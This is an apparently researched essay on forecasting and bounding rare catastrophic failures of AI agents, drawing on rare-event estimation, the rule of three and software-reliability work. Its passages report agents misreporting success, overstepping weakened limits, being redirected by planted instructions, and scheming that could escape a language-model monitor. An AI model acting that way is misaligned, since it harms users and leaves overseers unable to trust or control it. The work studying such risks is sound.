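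These results show that an innocent-looking instruction can shift a model's choices and that small samples give some information about the most extreme shifts. They are weaker evidence about power-seeking itself. One question asks whether the model would rather help a government agency analyse its existing policies or create new ones, and the second answer counts as misaligned, though many people would pick it without wanting power. Jones and colleagues warn that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions might not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

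### From 90,000 queries to a billion

The researchers needed to know the true answer to check their forecasts, so the largest deployments in these tests are about as big as a test set could be. Going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 takes about two tenfold steps, and the longest forecasts in the paper take about three. Going from 1,000 to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot.

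That is true of the picture, but nobody has checked whether the line holds over the additional three or four steps, and some evidence suggests it drifts. When the researchers used their forecasts to decide which of two models would find risky queries more efficiently, the forecasts tended to overestimate slightly, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. It was right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold.

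A developer could extrapolate less far by starting with a larger test set, which would also make the ten highest values more likely to lie in the true extremes. Going from a million queries to a billion is a thousandfold extrapolation, the largest that the experiments support. Developers could also repeat the forecast during deployment, as Jones and colleagues suggest, and check whether the highest elicitation probability rises as predicted.

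### Making the failure common, then reweighting

Extrapolation still needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and the version that takes little compute measures only the probability of one fixed sentence. *Importance sampling* can estimate the probability of a whole class of bad outputs without waiting for them to occur.

Suppose someone can't calculate the chance of 30 heads in a row from a fair coin and has to estimate it by tossing coins. The chance is one in 1.07 billion, so estimating it with the fair coin would take billions of attempts. A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives 30 heads in 4.2% of attempts, or about 42 times in 1,000. The fair coin is about 45 million times less likely to give 30 heads, because (0.5/0.9)³⁰ is about one in 45 million. Dividing the biased coin's 4.2% by 45 million therefore estimates the fair coin's chance, with an error of around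 15% after 1,000 attempts.

The method fails when the biased coin makes only some versions of the event common. Suppose the event is 30 throws that all land the same way, heads or tails, which is twice as likely as 30 heads alone. A coin biased towards heads will practically never produce 30 tails, so the estimate comes out at half the true value, with no sign of the mistake in the data. In theory the estimate is still right on average, because 30 tails would receive an enormous weight, but in practice nobody will see them.

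With a language model, the altered model corresponds to the biased coin. An output's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show why it is needed, they first put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had undergone safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, picking the most likely token at each step. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Sampling more answers could also change how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but gave harmful answers to more of the requests over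 10,000 samples.

The researchers then shifted each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, while keeping the altered version as close to the original as they could. Their reweighted estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, a number at which plain sampling would produce no harmful answers 95% of the time.

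The checks are weak for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. The reference counts came from 10,000 samples each, in which a one-in-10,000 event appears once on average, and the comparison left out requests whose samples contained no harmful answers. Some estimates are far too low to confirm by counting, down to 5 in a trillion for one request. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs, including the judge's false alarms. If the judge flags one harmless answer in 100,000, no estimate of the true rate below that level can be trusted, even with better sampling.

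Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For the request with the 5-in-a-trillion estimate, the estimate for the worst rewording was 1.5 in 1,000. If users chose evenly among the 25 versions, the average risk would be at least 6 in 100,000, more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk across users.

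The researchers recommend estimating the risk of many queries and forecasting from the whole set, much as Jones and colleagues do. Using 30% of the reworded requests, they predicted the highest risk in the remaining 70% well. This was an easy test because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, with a random split, probably contained rewordings of the same requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests using estimates from its own rare-event method in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

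### Estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues measure much rarer events by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original, and the training adjusts this penalty according to how widely the importance weights of the sampled outputs vary. If the penalty is too weak, the copy settles on a few easy ways to produce the event and misses the others. If it is too strong, the event stays rare.

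The training needs a signal that guides it towards the failure before the failure has ever occurred. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes something important. It may be hard to score how close a run came to that outcome, but the agent must issue a delete command to cause it, so the training can push towards delete commands in general. Many of these will be harmless, which wastes samples but doesn't spoil the estimate, as leaving out a common route to the failure would.

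Their experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. None involved agents or deletions. Most events were the appearance of a chosen word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers chose such events because they could find the true probability independently. At every step of an ordinary text, the model gives the probability that the chosen word comes next. Adding these probabilities until the word appears, or until the text ends if it never does, gives an accurate total. No similar shortcut exists for an event like "the agent deleted something important".

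For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the computing needed to train the copy. In one set of tests on GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 texts after training to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The saving disappears for common events, because training takes the same amount of computing whatever the probability. For a sequence of three ordinary words with a probability of 0.26%, plain sampling used about 60 times less computing.

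The saving was also smaller for harder events. It was 11-fold for the rarest event that required three words in any order, which had a probability of about 4 in a million. Yang and colleagues think that controlling the spread of the weights may be harder for larger models and more complex events. Real agent failures would involve both, so the 800-fold figure is better read as what the method achieves under good conditions.

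### What a sixteenfold error does

With 128 texts per estimate after training, 95% of estimates fell within an error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about 16-fold in either direction. This is impressive for events rarer than one in 10 million, but less useful for deciding whether to let agents take a billion actions.

The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe when the estimated p is right and when the true value is 16 times lower or higher, assuming independent actions.

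| Estimated expected number np | True p is 16 times lower | Estimate is right | True p is 16 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the estimated number of catastrophes is 1, the true expected number could be anywhere from 0.06 to 16, so the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 6% to near certainty. This error hardly changes the decision at the top and bottom of the table, so the estimate is good enough to accept a model whose risk is a thousand times lower than it needs to be, or to reject one whose risk is a hundred times too high. It can't settle the cases in between. Cutting the error to a factor of two would narrow the chance for an estimate of 1 to between 39% and 86%.

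More actions don't average the error away, because it is the kind of shared uncertainty about p that the gamma formula describes.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

Plain sampling, extrapolation and importance sampling all need a rule for converting the risk of one attempt into the risk of many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) test such rules in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They try each of 159 fixed harmful requests many times and estimate what share will succeed at least once in N attempts.

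If every request had the same success probability p, the expected share that succeed at least once in N attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When requests differ, using their average probability as p makes this estimate too high. For example, if half of requests succeed 2% of the time and half never do, the average of 1% predicts that nearly all will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 50%.

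Giving each request its own observed rate corrects this but creates the opposite error. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of never succeeding in the first 100. Its observed rate is then zero, and the formula predicts that it will never succeed, although its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, and estimate its shape from all the counts together. A request with no successes then probably has a low success rate, though the rate could be zero. Under this model, the share of requests that have never succeeded after N attempts falls as a fixed negative power of N, much more slowly than the (1 − p)ᴺ expected if every request had the same success rate p.

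From 100 attempts per request, the beta model predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Predictions from each request's own observed rate had an average error of 12.04 points and were nearly always too low. The tests covered 12 combinations of model, request source and judge, so the advantage isn't specific to one setting, but they extrapolated only tenfold. Rankings could also reverse with more attempts, as one setting had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

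For agents, this applies when the same situation recurs, such as a clean-up job that runs every night on the same server. The command may always be safe on some servers, but any server where it carries a small nightly risk will eventually fail. An owner who assumed that servers with no failures in the first 100 nights carry no risk would therefore underestimate how many will fail within 1,000 nights.

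### From text to agents

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Feng and colleagues say their fitted numbers may change if the requests do. Past usage can supply realistic test queries for a chatbot that people use in the same way every month. But agents are moving into new kinds of work, and people who want to cause harm adjust their inputs to the model they are using. A blank setting that appears on one server in a million may be missing from the test set. If it is, neither a line through the top ten queries nor a better estimate for each query would reveal it.

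Long outputs are a particular problem for importance sampling. An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the altered model and the original build up. If the logarithm of each ratio varies by about 0.1, independently from token to token, the weights typically vary by a factor of 2 over 50 tokens and by a factor of about 20,000 over 10,000 tokens, a length an agent can easily reach in one run. A few outputs would then dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues found that their method continued to work between 10 and 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. To limit the problem, testers could alter the model only at the decisive step, such as when the agent has found the folder and is about to act, but the estimate would then apply only to runs that reach that exact point.

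*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates how often ten open-weight models and two frontier models consume resources on a severe scale, which is costly but far from catastrophic. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that a small set of new tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case in deployment. It uses the forecasting framework of Jones and colleagues, and according to the paper this may be the framework's first application outside language-model behaviour. None of these experiments forecasts a rare, damaging action by a frontier language model over a long run and then checks the forecast against what happened.

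Measuring what a model writes can't fully determine p, the chance that an action causes a catastrophe, because the harm from a deletion also depends on what is on the server. If a model nearly always deletes a folder without looking, ten runs are enough to measure that behaviour, but finding out how often the folder holds something vital takes a survey of servers.

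## What a record without catastrophe can prove

A developer who can't estimate p from experiments still has a record of what its agents have done. If that record contains no catastrophe, it is a *clean record*, and it limits how large p can be.

### The rule of three

If each action independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that n actions cause none is about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance is 5% when np is 2.996, or when p is about 3/n. If p were higher, fewer than one in 20 records of n actions would be free of catastrophe. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the upper 95% confidence limit on p when no catastrophe has occurred in n actions, a result known as the *rule of three*.

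In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works for more than about 30 trials. At 30 it gives an upper limit of 10%, close to the exact limit of 9.5%. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above 3%. Selective publication weakens such claims further. If 20 surgeons each do 100 operations with a 3% complication rate, about one will have a clean record by luck, and that surgeon has the most reason to publish.

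*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients reacted to the new one. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. Showing at the same confidence that the new agent is no worse would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

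Road testing of self-driving cars has the same problem. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND research institute that demonstrating a rate of about one death per 100 million miles would take 275 million test miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published a record of its own coding agents' behaviour inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, it had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. The monitor is a language model that grades suspicious runs by severity. About 1,000 runs set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. No real run set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently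 pursues a hidden aim.

For 30 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 10 million per run. At that limit, we would still expect 100 such events in a billion runs, which agents worldwide would complete in 50 days at the 20 million runs a day assumed earlier. "Tens of millions" could also mean 20 million or 90 million, which would put the limit at about 1 in 7 million or 1 in 30 million. However many runs a clean record covers, it allows up to three expected events in the same number of further runs.

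The limit applies to alerts, so the limit on the true rate depends on what share of severe cases the monitor catches. If it catches half, the limit on the true rate doubles to 1 in 5 million. If it never recognises some kind of scheming, the record sets no limit on that kind. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, along with others they had missed. This shows that it catches what a person would notice, but people would also miss a well-hidden scheme.

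The rule also assumes the runs are independent. If they came in blocks of 1,000 that fail or succeed together, 30 million runs would count as 30,000 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 1 in 10,000.

An agent could also cause a catastrophe without scheming, for example by deleting a vital folder by mistake, and its run might never receive the highest grade. The record covers only one setting. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, which is a different setting.

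### Forecasting the next runs

The rule of three gives an upper bound on p, but someone deciding whether to keep using agents needs to know the chance of a catastrophe in the next m runs. Calculating it requires a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before anyone saw the record. The simplest is the *uniform prior*, under which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible.

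Under this prior, p can be pictured as the position of a marker dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each run is another random point on the line, and it fails if it lands to the left of the marker. All n runs are clean exactly when the marker is the leftmost point. Each of the n + 1 points, including the marker, is equally likely to be leftmost, so the chance of this is 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, the chance that n + m runs are all clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the next m runs are clean if the first n were. The chance of at least one failure in the next m runs is then m/(n + m + 1).

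This is almost exactly 50% if m equals n, and 99% if m is 100 times n. After OpenAI's record, taken as 30 million runs, the forecast for the next billion runs is 97%.

After a series with no events, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three on the expected number of events in a second series of the same length. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people often mistake this for a limit on the actual number. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least k events in the second series is one in 2ᵏ, so there is a 6.25% chance of more than three. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a rule of four for forecasting the actual number.

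Another standard choice, the *Jeffreys prior*, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Statisticians like it because its results don't depend on whether they express the risk as p or as some function of p. Under this prior, the chance that the next m runs are clean is about √(n/(n + m)), so the chance of at least one failure is 29% when m equals n and 90% when m is 100 times n. More generally, the chance of a clean continuation is about (n/(n + m))ᵃ, where the exponent a is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.5 for Jeffreys. This exponent plays the same role as the shape parameter in the earlier calculation with an uncertain p. The table gives the chance of at least one failure in the next m runs after n clean ones.

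| Prior | m = n/100 | m = n | m = 10n | m = 100n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1) | 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5) | 0.5% | 29% | 70% | 90% |
| a = 0.1 | 0.1% | 7% | 21% | 37% |

Every row uses the same record. Winkler and colleagues conclude that when standard priors disagree this much, nobody can call the analysis objective. They also find both standard priors unrealistic, because each gives p an even chance of being above 50%, and nobody believes that about a drug reaction or an agent's catastrophes. For agents, very small values of p matter more. Under the uniform prior, the chance that p is below one in a billion is itself one in a billion, and under Jeffreys it is about one in 50,000. Using either prior therefore assumes that a very safe agent is almost impossible, and the record has to outweigh that assumption.

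Among priors meant to express ignorance, Tuyl and colleagues still prefer the uniform one. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they assume an expected risk of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 event-free patients, the upper limit is 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Most of that reduction comes from the prior, which is justified because doctors had long experience with a similar product. For AI agents that do new kinds of work, nobody has a measured rate from a similar predecessor.

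Choosing a high value of p to be on the safe side can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using that limit as the rate gives a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, while using the average rate, based on the record and on experts' opinions, gives 5.3%. The upper limit exaggerates how often the test is wrong, and so understates the chance that the baby is sick. Similarly, a developer who took 3/n as a monitor's false-alarm rate would be too quick to dismiss its first alert at the highest severity.

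### Three hundred clean years

Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without one, at a constant volume of actions, whatever that volume is. By the rule of three, the clean record must be long enough that three catastrophes would be expected if the yearly chance were 1%, and at that rate only 0.01 are expected each year.

Shorter records prove little at this confidence level. One year without a catastrophe rules out only yearly risks above 95%, and ten years rule out those above 26%. Ruling out a yearly risk of 10% takes about 28 years.

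Growth in the number of runs makes this worse. If volume rises sevenfold every year, all previous years together contain only a sixth as many runs as the next year. Even if none of those past runs caused a catastrophe, the forecast chance of one in the coming year is 86% under the uniform prior and 62% under the Jeffreys prior. Both forecasts stay the same every year, however long the clean record becomes.

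Testing could supply the missing exposure. At 20 million runs a day, 300 years contain about 2.2 trillion runs, which would use as many tokens as Google's models process in 71 years at their May 2026 rate. If all the risk lies in the 8 million irreversible calls a day, testers could start the agent just before each of those calls and skip the rest. This would still take about 880 billion tests of one call each, or seven months of Google's token volume at the same rate. The tests count as evidence only if an agent that testers place in front of a decision behaves like one that got there by itself.

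### Testing for ultra-high reliability

Engineers reached these limits with safety-critical software in the early 1990s. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. It shows that if every failure rate is assumed to be equally plausible beforehand, a program that has run for any period without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. A program would therefore need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have even odds of lasting another billion.

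A strong prior belief that a program is reliable shortens the test, but most of the final confidence then comes from that belief. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours without a failure that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. The observer has to start out believing that the chance is 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

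Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either. In failure data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from the testing of a command and control system, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program must run for another period without failure before we can be confident in it. A new version of a language model changes far more than a repair does, and the old model's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

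*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, reached the same conclusion. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, seeing one failure takes about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper makes an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. If the same system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing one copy for 1.3 years would be enough. Agents partly fit this exception, since a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and reset each one afterwards. To show that the risk is at most one in a billion per run, the rule of three requires three billion clean runs, or about five weeks of Google's volume. That is expensive but possible, while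 the 2.2 trillion runs needed to show a yearly chance of at most 1% are far out of reach.

Butler and Finelli also examined a common answer to the problem, which is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions and do so independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But they argue that tests can't confirm independence in very reliable systems, though they can refute it in systems that fail often. Suppose each of the three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, there would be about three joint failures in ten billion hours. If the true rate is one in ten million hours, a century of testing has a 92% chance of revealing none, and an engineer who then assumed independence would rate the system several hundred times safer than it is. A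 developer who multiplies the failure rates of an agent and its monitor has the same problem, because multiplying them assumes that they fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers built such reliable software, nobody would know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. Neither paper claims that such software can't exist.

### Evidence from design

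Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers' other knowledge of a system, such as how they built it, what they checked and how earlier products turned out, adds only modestly to the confidence they can get from testing. If a method has produced n products and all of them succeeded, a uniform prior gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will succeed. A developer with five safe models in a row could therefore give the sixth about an 86% chance of being safe, if it resembles the others. A clean test of the sixth model would raise that confidence, but not dramatically.

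In their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to being cited as having set a fixed ceiling on the reliability anyone can claim, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the ceiling depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, but the limit then depends on whether people can trust the simulator and the program that judges its results. Littlewood and Strigini also say that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults at all, and provides little evidence of how often a faulty one fails.

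In *Explaining Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby considers a family of airliners whose software has caused no catastrophic failure in 100 million hours of operation. That record alone gives about even odds that the next 100 million hours will also be free of catastrophic failure. Software assurance, meaning the reviews, analyses and tests done before approval, supplies the prior belief that the record lacks. Rushby finds it "almost easier to believe" that the software has no faults than that its faults cause failures so rarely. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an experimental test of a theory that turns confidence in the absence of faults into a conservative forecast.

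Suppose experts are 90% sure that a program has no faults, but know nothing about its failure rate if it does. After n clean runs, the chance of a failure in the next n is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. For the next 100n runs it is at most 9.5%, compared with 99%. However many runs follow, it can't exceed 10%, because only a faulty program can fail.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses such evidence to plan the gradual introduction of a new system. Operators start small, and safe operation at each stage supports the next expansion. Under the uniform prior, a stage with at most a 1% chance of failure can add only about 1% to the runs completed so far. If operators are instead 90% confident beforehand that the program has no faults, the stage can add nearly 30%.

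All of this depends on the 90%, and expert assessments can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt matters. Suppose analysts offer a proof that a mission has a one in 10 million chance of failing, but there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and the real figure is one in 100. The average risk is then about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times what the analysts claim.

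A clean record quickly removes that kind of doubt when the possible error is large. If the failure rate were one in 100, the chance of 1,000 missions without failure would be about one in 23,000, so after such a record the average risk falls to around one in 7 million. But if a wrong proof means a rate of one in 1,000, a clean record of that length is unsurprising, and the average risk stays at about one in 25,000. Small errors in a safety argument therefore take much longer to detect, and over a billion actions a small error is enough to cause a catastrophe.

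A claim of 90% confidence that a language model has no faults would be hard to defend, because nobody writes these models line by line from a specification and they make visible mistakes. Design evidence is more convincing for the ordinary software around the model. If the server blocks an agent from deleting anything outside one folder, the risk of a wrong deletion elsewhere depends on the permission system, which engineers can inspect. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar recommendation in 1993, to design the software's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable.

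### Harm that takes several steps

The rule of three treats a catastrophe as the result of a single trial. But some outcomes that worry developers take several steps, such as an agent setting up its own servers and copying itself to them. Agents very rarely complete such tasks in tests, so testers divide each task into milestones, start the agent at each one and check whether it passes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what testers can conclude from a *clean sheet*, a set of trials in which the agent failed every time.

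In 2024, Phuong and colleagues ran a test with four milestones on two early Gemini models. On one task, both models failed all ten unaided tries at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this test to calculate how many attempts (single tries at one milestone) an agent could make in deployment while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

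The difference comes from how successes can combine. Forty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per milestone, if all four are equally hard, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is 2.5%. When failure erases progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 16,600. In 169 attempts there are 166 places where such a streak could start, and 166 divided by 16,600 is 1%. (A computer-assisted proof, which counts more exactly, extends the limit to 185 attempts.)

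When the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. Each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, so the agent has a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts and a 1.2% chance within 11, which makes the limit ten. Given 169 attempts, it would almost certainly finish.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. While completion of a four-milestone task remains rare, ten times as many attempts make it about ten times as likely if failure erases all progress, about 100 times as likely if the agent saves its progress after every second milestone, and up to 10,000 times as likely if it keeps every milestone. For a million attempts and a risk limit of one in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that such a task requires about 1,200 failed tests if failure erases all progress and about 16 million if the agent keeps every milestone. Whether an agent's files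 survive a failed session can therefore matter more than the number of tests.

Their results assume that, at every milestone and after any history, the agent's chance of success in deployment is no higher than in the test. They call this the *transport assumption*, and the tests themselves can't check it. The assumption fails if the situation that testers prepare is harder than the one an agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues showing that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. Their model also allows only one route to the goal, while a real agent may find another.

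An average over deployment isn't enough to satisfy the assumption, because attempts can succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose that in 8.8% of deployments the agent has something that makes every step succeed, such as a leaked password, and in the rest every step fails. Tests that each start in a fresh deployment would measure an 8.8% success rate per milestone. If attempts were independent, the agent would reach two milestones in two attempts 0.8% of the time, but this agent reaches both in 8.8% of deployments. The assumption also fails if the agent learns between attempts. An agent that keeps notes on what went wrong may be more likely to succeed on its hundredth try than on its first, and ten tries from a prepared state measure only the beginning of that improvement.

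## Whether AI agents fail separately or together

How much a clean record proves depends on whether runs fail independently, and nobody has measured how much catastrophes caused by AI agents depend on one another. Researchers have measured dependence for wrong answers and failed tasks. In 2026, AI developers also disclosed a series of incidents in which agents exceeded their permitted limits, in one case hundreds of agents at once.

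### Different models, same wrong answers

Using several companies' models limits the damage from a shared flaw only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three sets of data. On one public leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on another, 71 models answered 14,042. In the third set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For each pair of models on a leaderboard, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

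When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key marks every model that gives the correct answer as wrong.

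Pairs of models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Errors in the answer key could explain part of that pattern. If the rest of the pattern is real, the models businesses most want to use are also the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

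The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail on the same question, which matters for safeguards. Two models that each miss 10% of questions could miss the same tenth or entirely different ones. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring shared failures when they used one model to mark the others' answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and the effect was often larger for models from its own company. An AI monitor that checks an agent from the same family may have the same weakness.

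They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant is unsuitable at every firm. All three tests concern answers and ratings, so they are indirect evidence about agents that delete files or move money.

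### Copies of one model on the same task

Better evidence on copies comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on software tasks, running each agent several times per task. Analyses of these data usually treat the runs as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who studied 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this assumption "certainly wrong". Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when one model ran the same task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would be expected in about 60% of cases.

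So a model tends to either succeed or fail consistently at a given task. This resembles the blocks of actions that fail together in the earlier arithmetic. If a model misreads the folder layout on one server, it will probably misread it on every server with the same layout. The effective number of trials is then closer to the number of distinct situations than to the number of actions. The finding doesn't show that failures in different situations are linked.

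Copies that start at the same time might also share a temporary fault, such as a slow network. Zhao compared runs of the same task that started close together with runs that started at other times. The excess correlation among runs that started close together was −0.04 in one release of METR's data and 0.01 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against shared faults, because in simulations the test detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time, and a correlation of one in 10 million can matter over a billion actions.

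### Different models in the same surroundings

Agents can also fail together because something around them is wrong. Lia and Dipta (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* with 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps. They added up to four ordinary hazards to the apps while keeping the user's instruction and the correct result the same. The hazards were a message from another person asking the agent to change the task, an instruction planted in a record, a request that involved an app outside the task, and an error that left it unclear whether a change had gone through.

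Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all four hazards were present. Every model did worse, and the strongest models lost the most percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Messages from other people had the largest effect, causing agents to fail 42% of the tasks they would otherwise have passed. Agents also falsely claimed success in 61% of runs, compared with 27% without hazards.

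Retrying helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the clean tasks in a single try, but with all the hazards present it failed all four tries on 56% of tasks. The four tries weren't necessarily linked, because independent tries that each had a 13.5% chance of passing would give the same result. The surroundings caused the drop, since nothing else changed between the two sets of tasks. This corresponds to the common-cause failures that nuclear engineers allow for, and replacing one model with another would remove only part of the risk.

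Bouke (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues that suggests the same thing. Agents went out of control in 55% of runs where they had both weakened limits and an opportunity to overstep them. In another set of domains, the rate was 62%, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the original limits.

### Steps within one task

The formula for independent actions, (1 − p)ⁿ, can also describe the steps of a single run. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied a version of it to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

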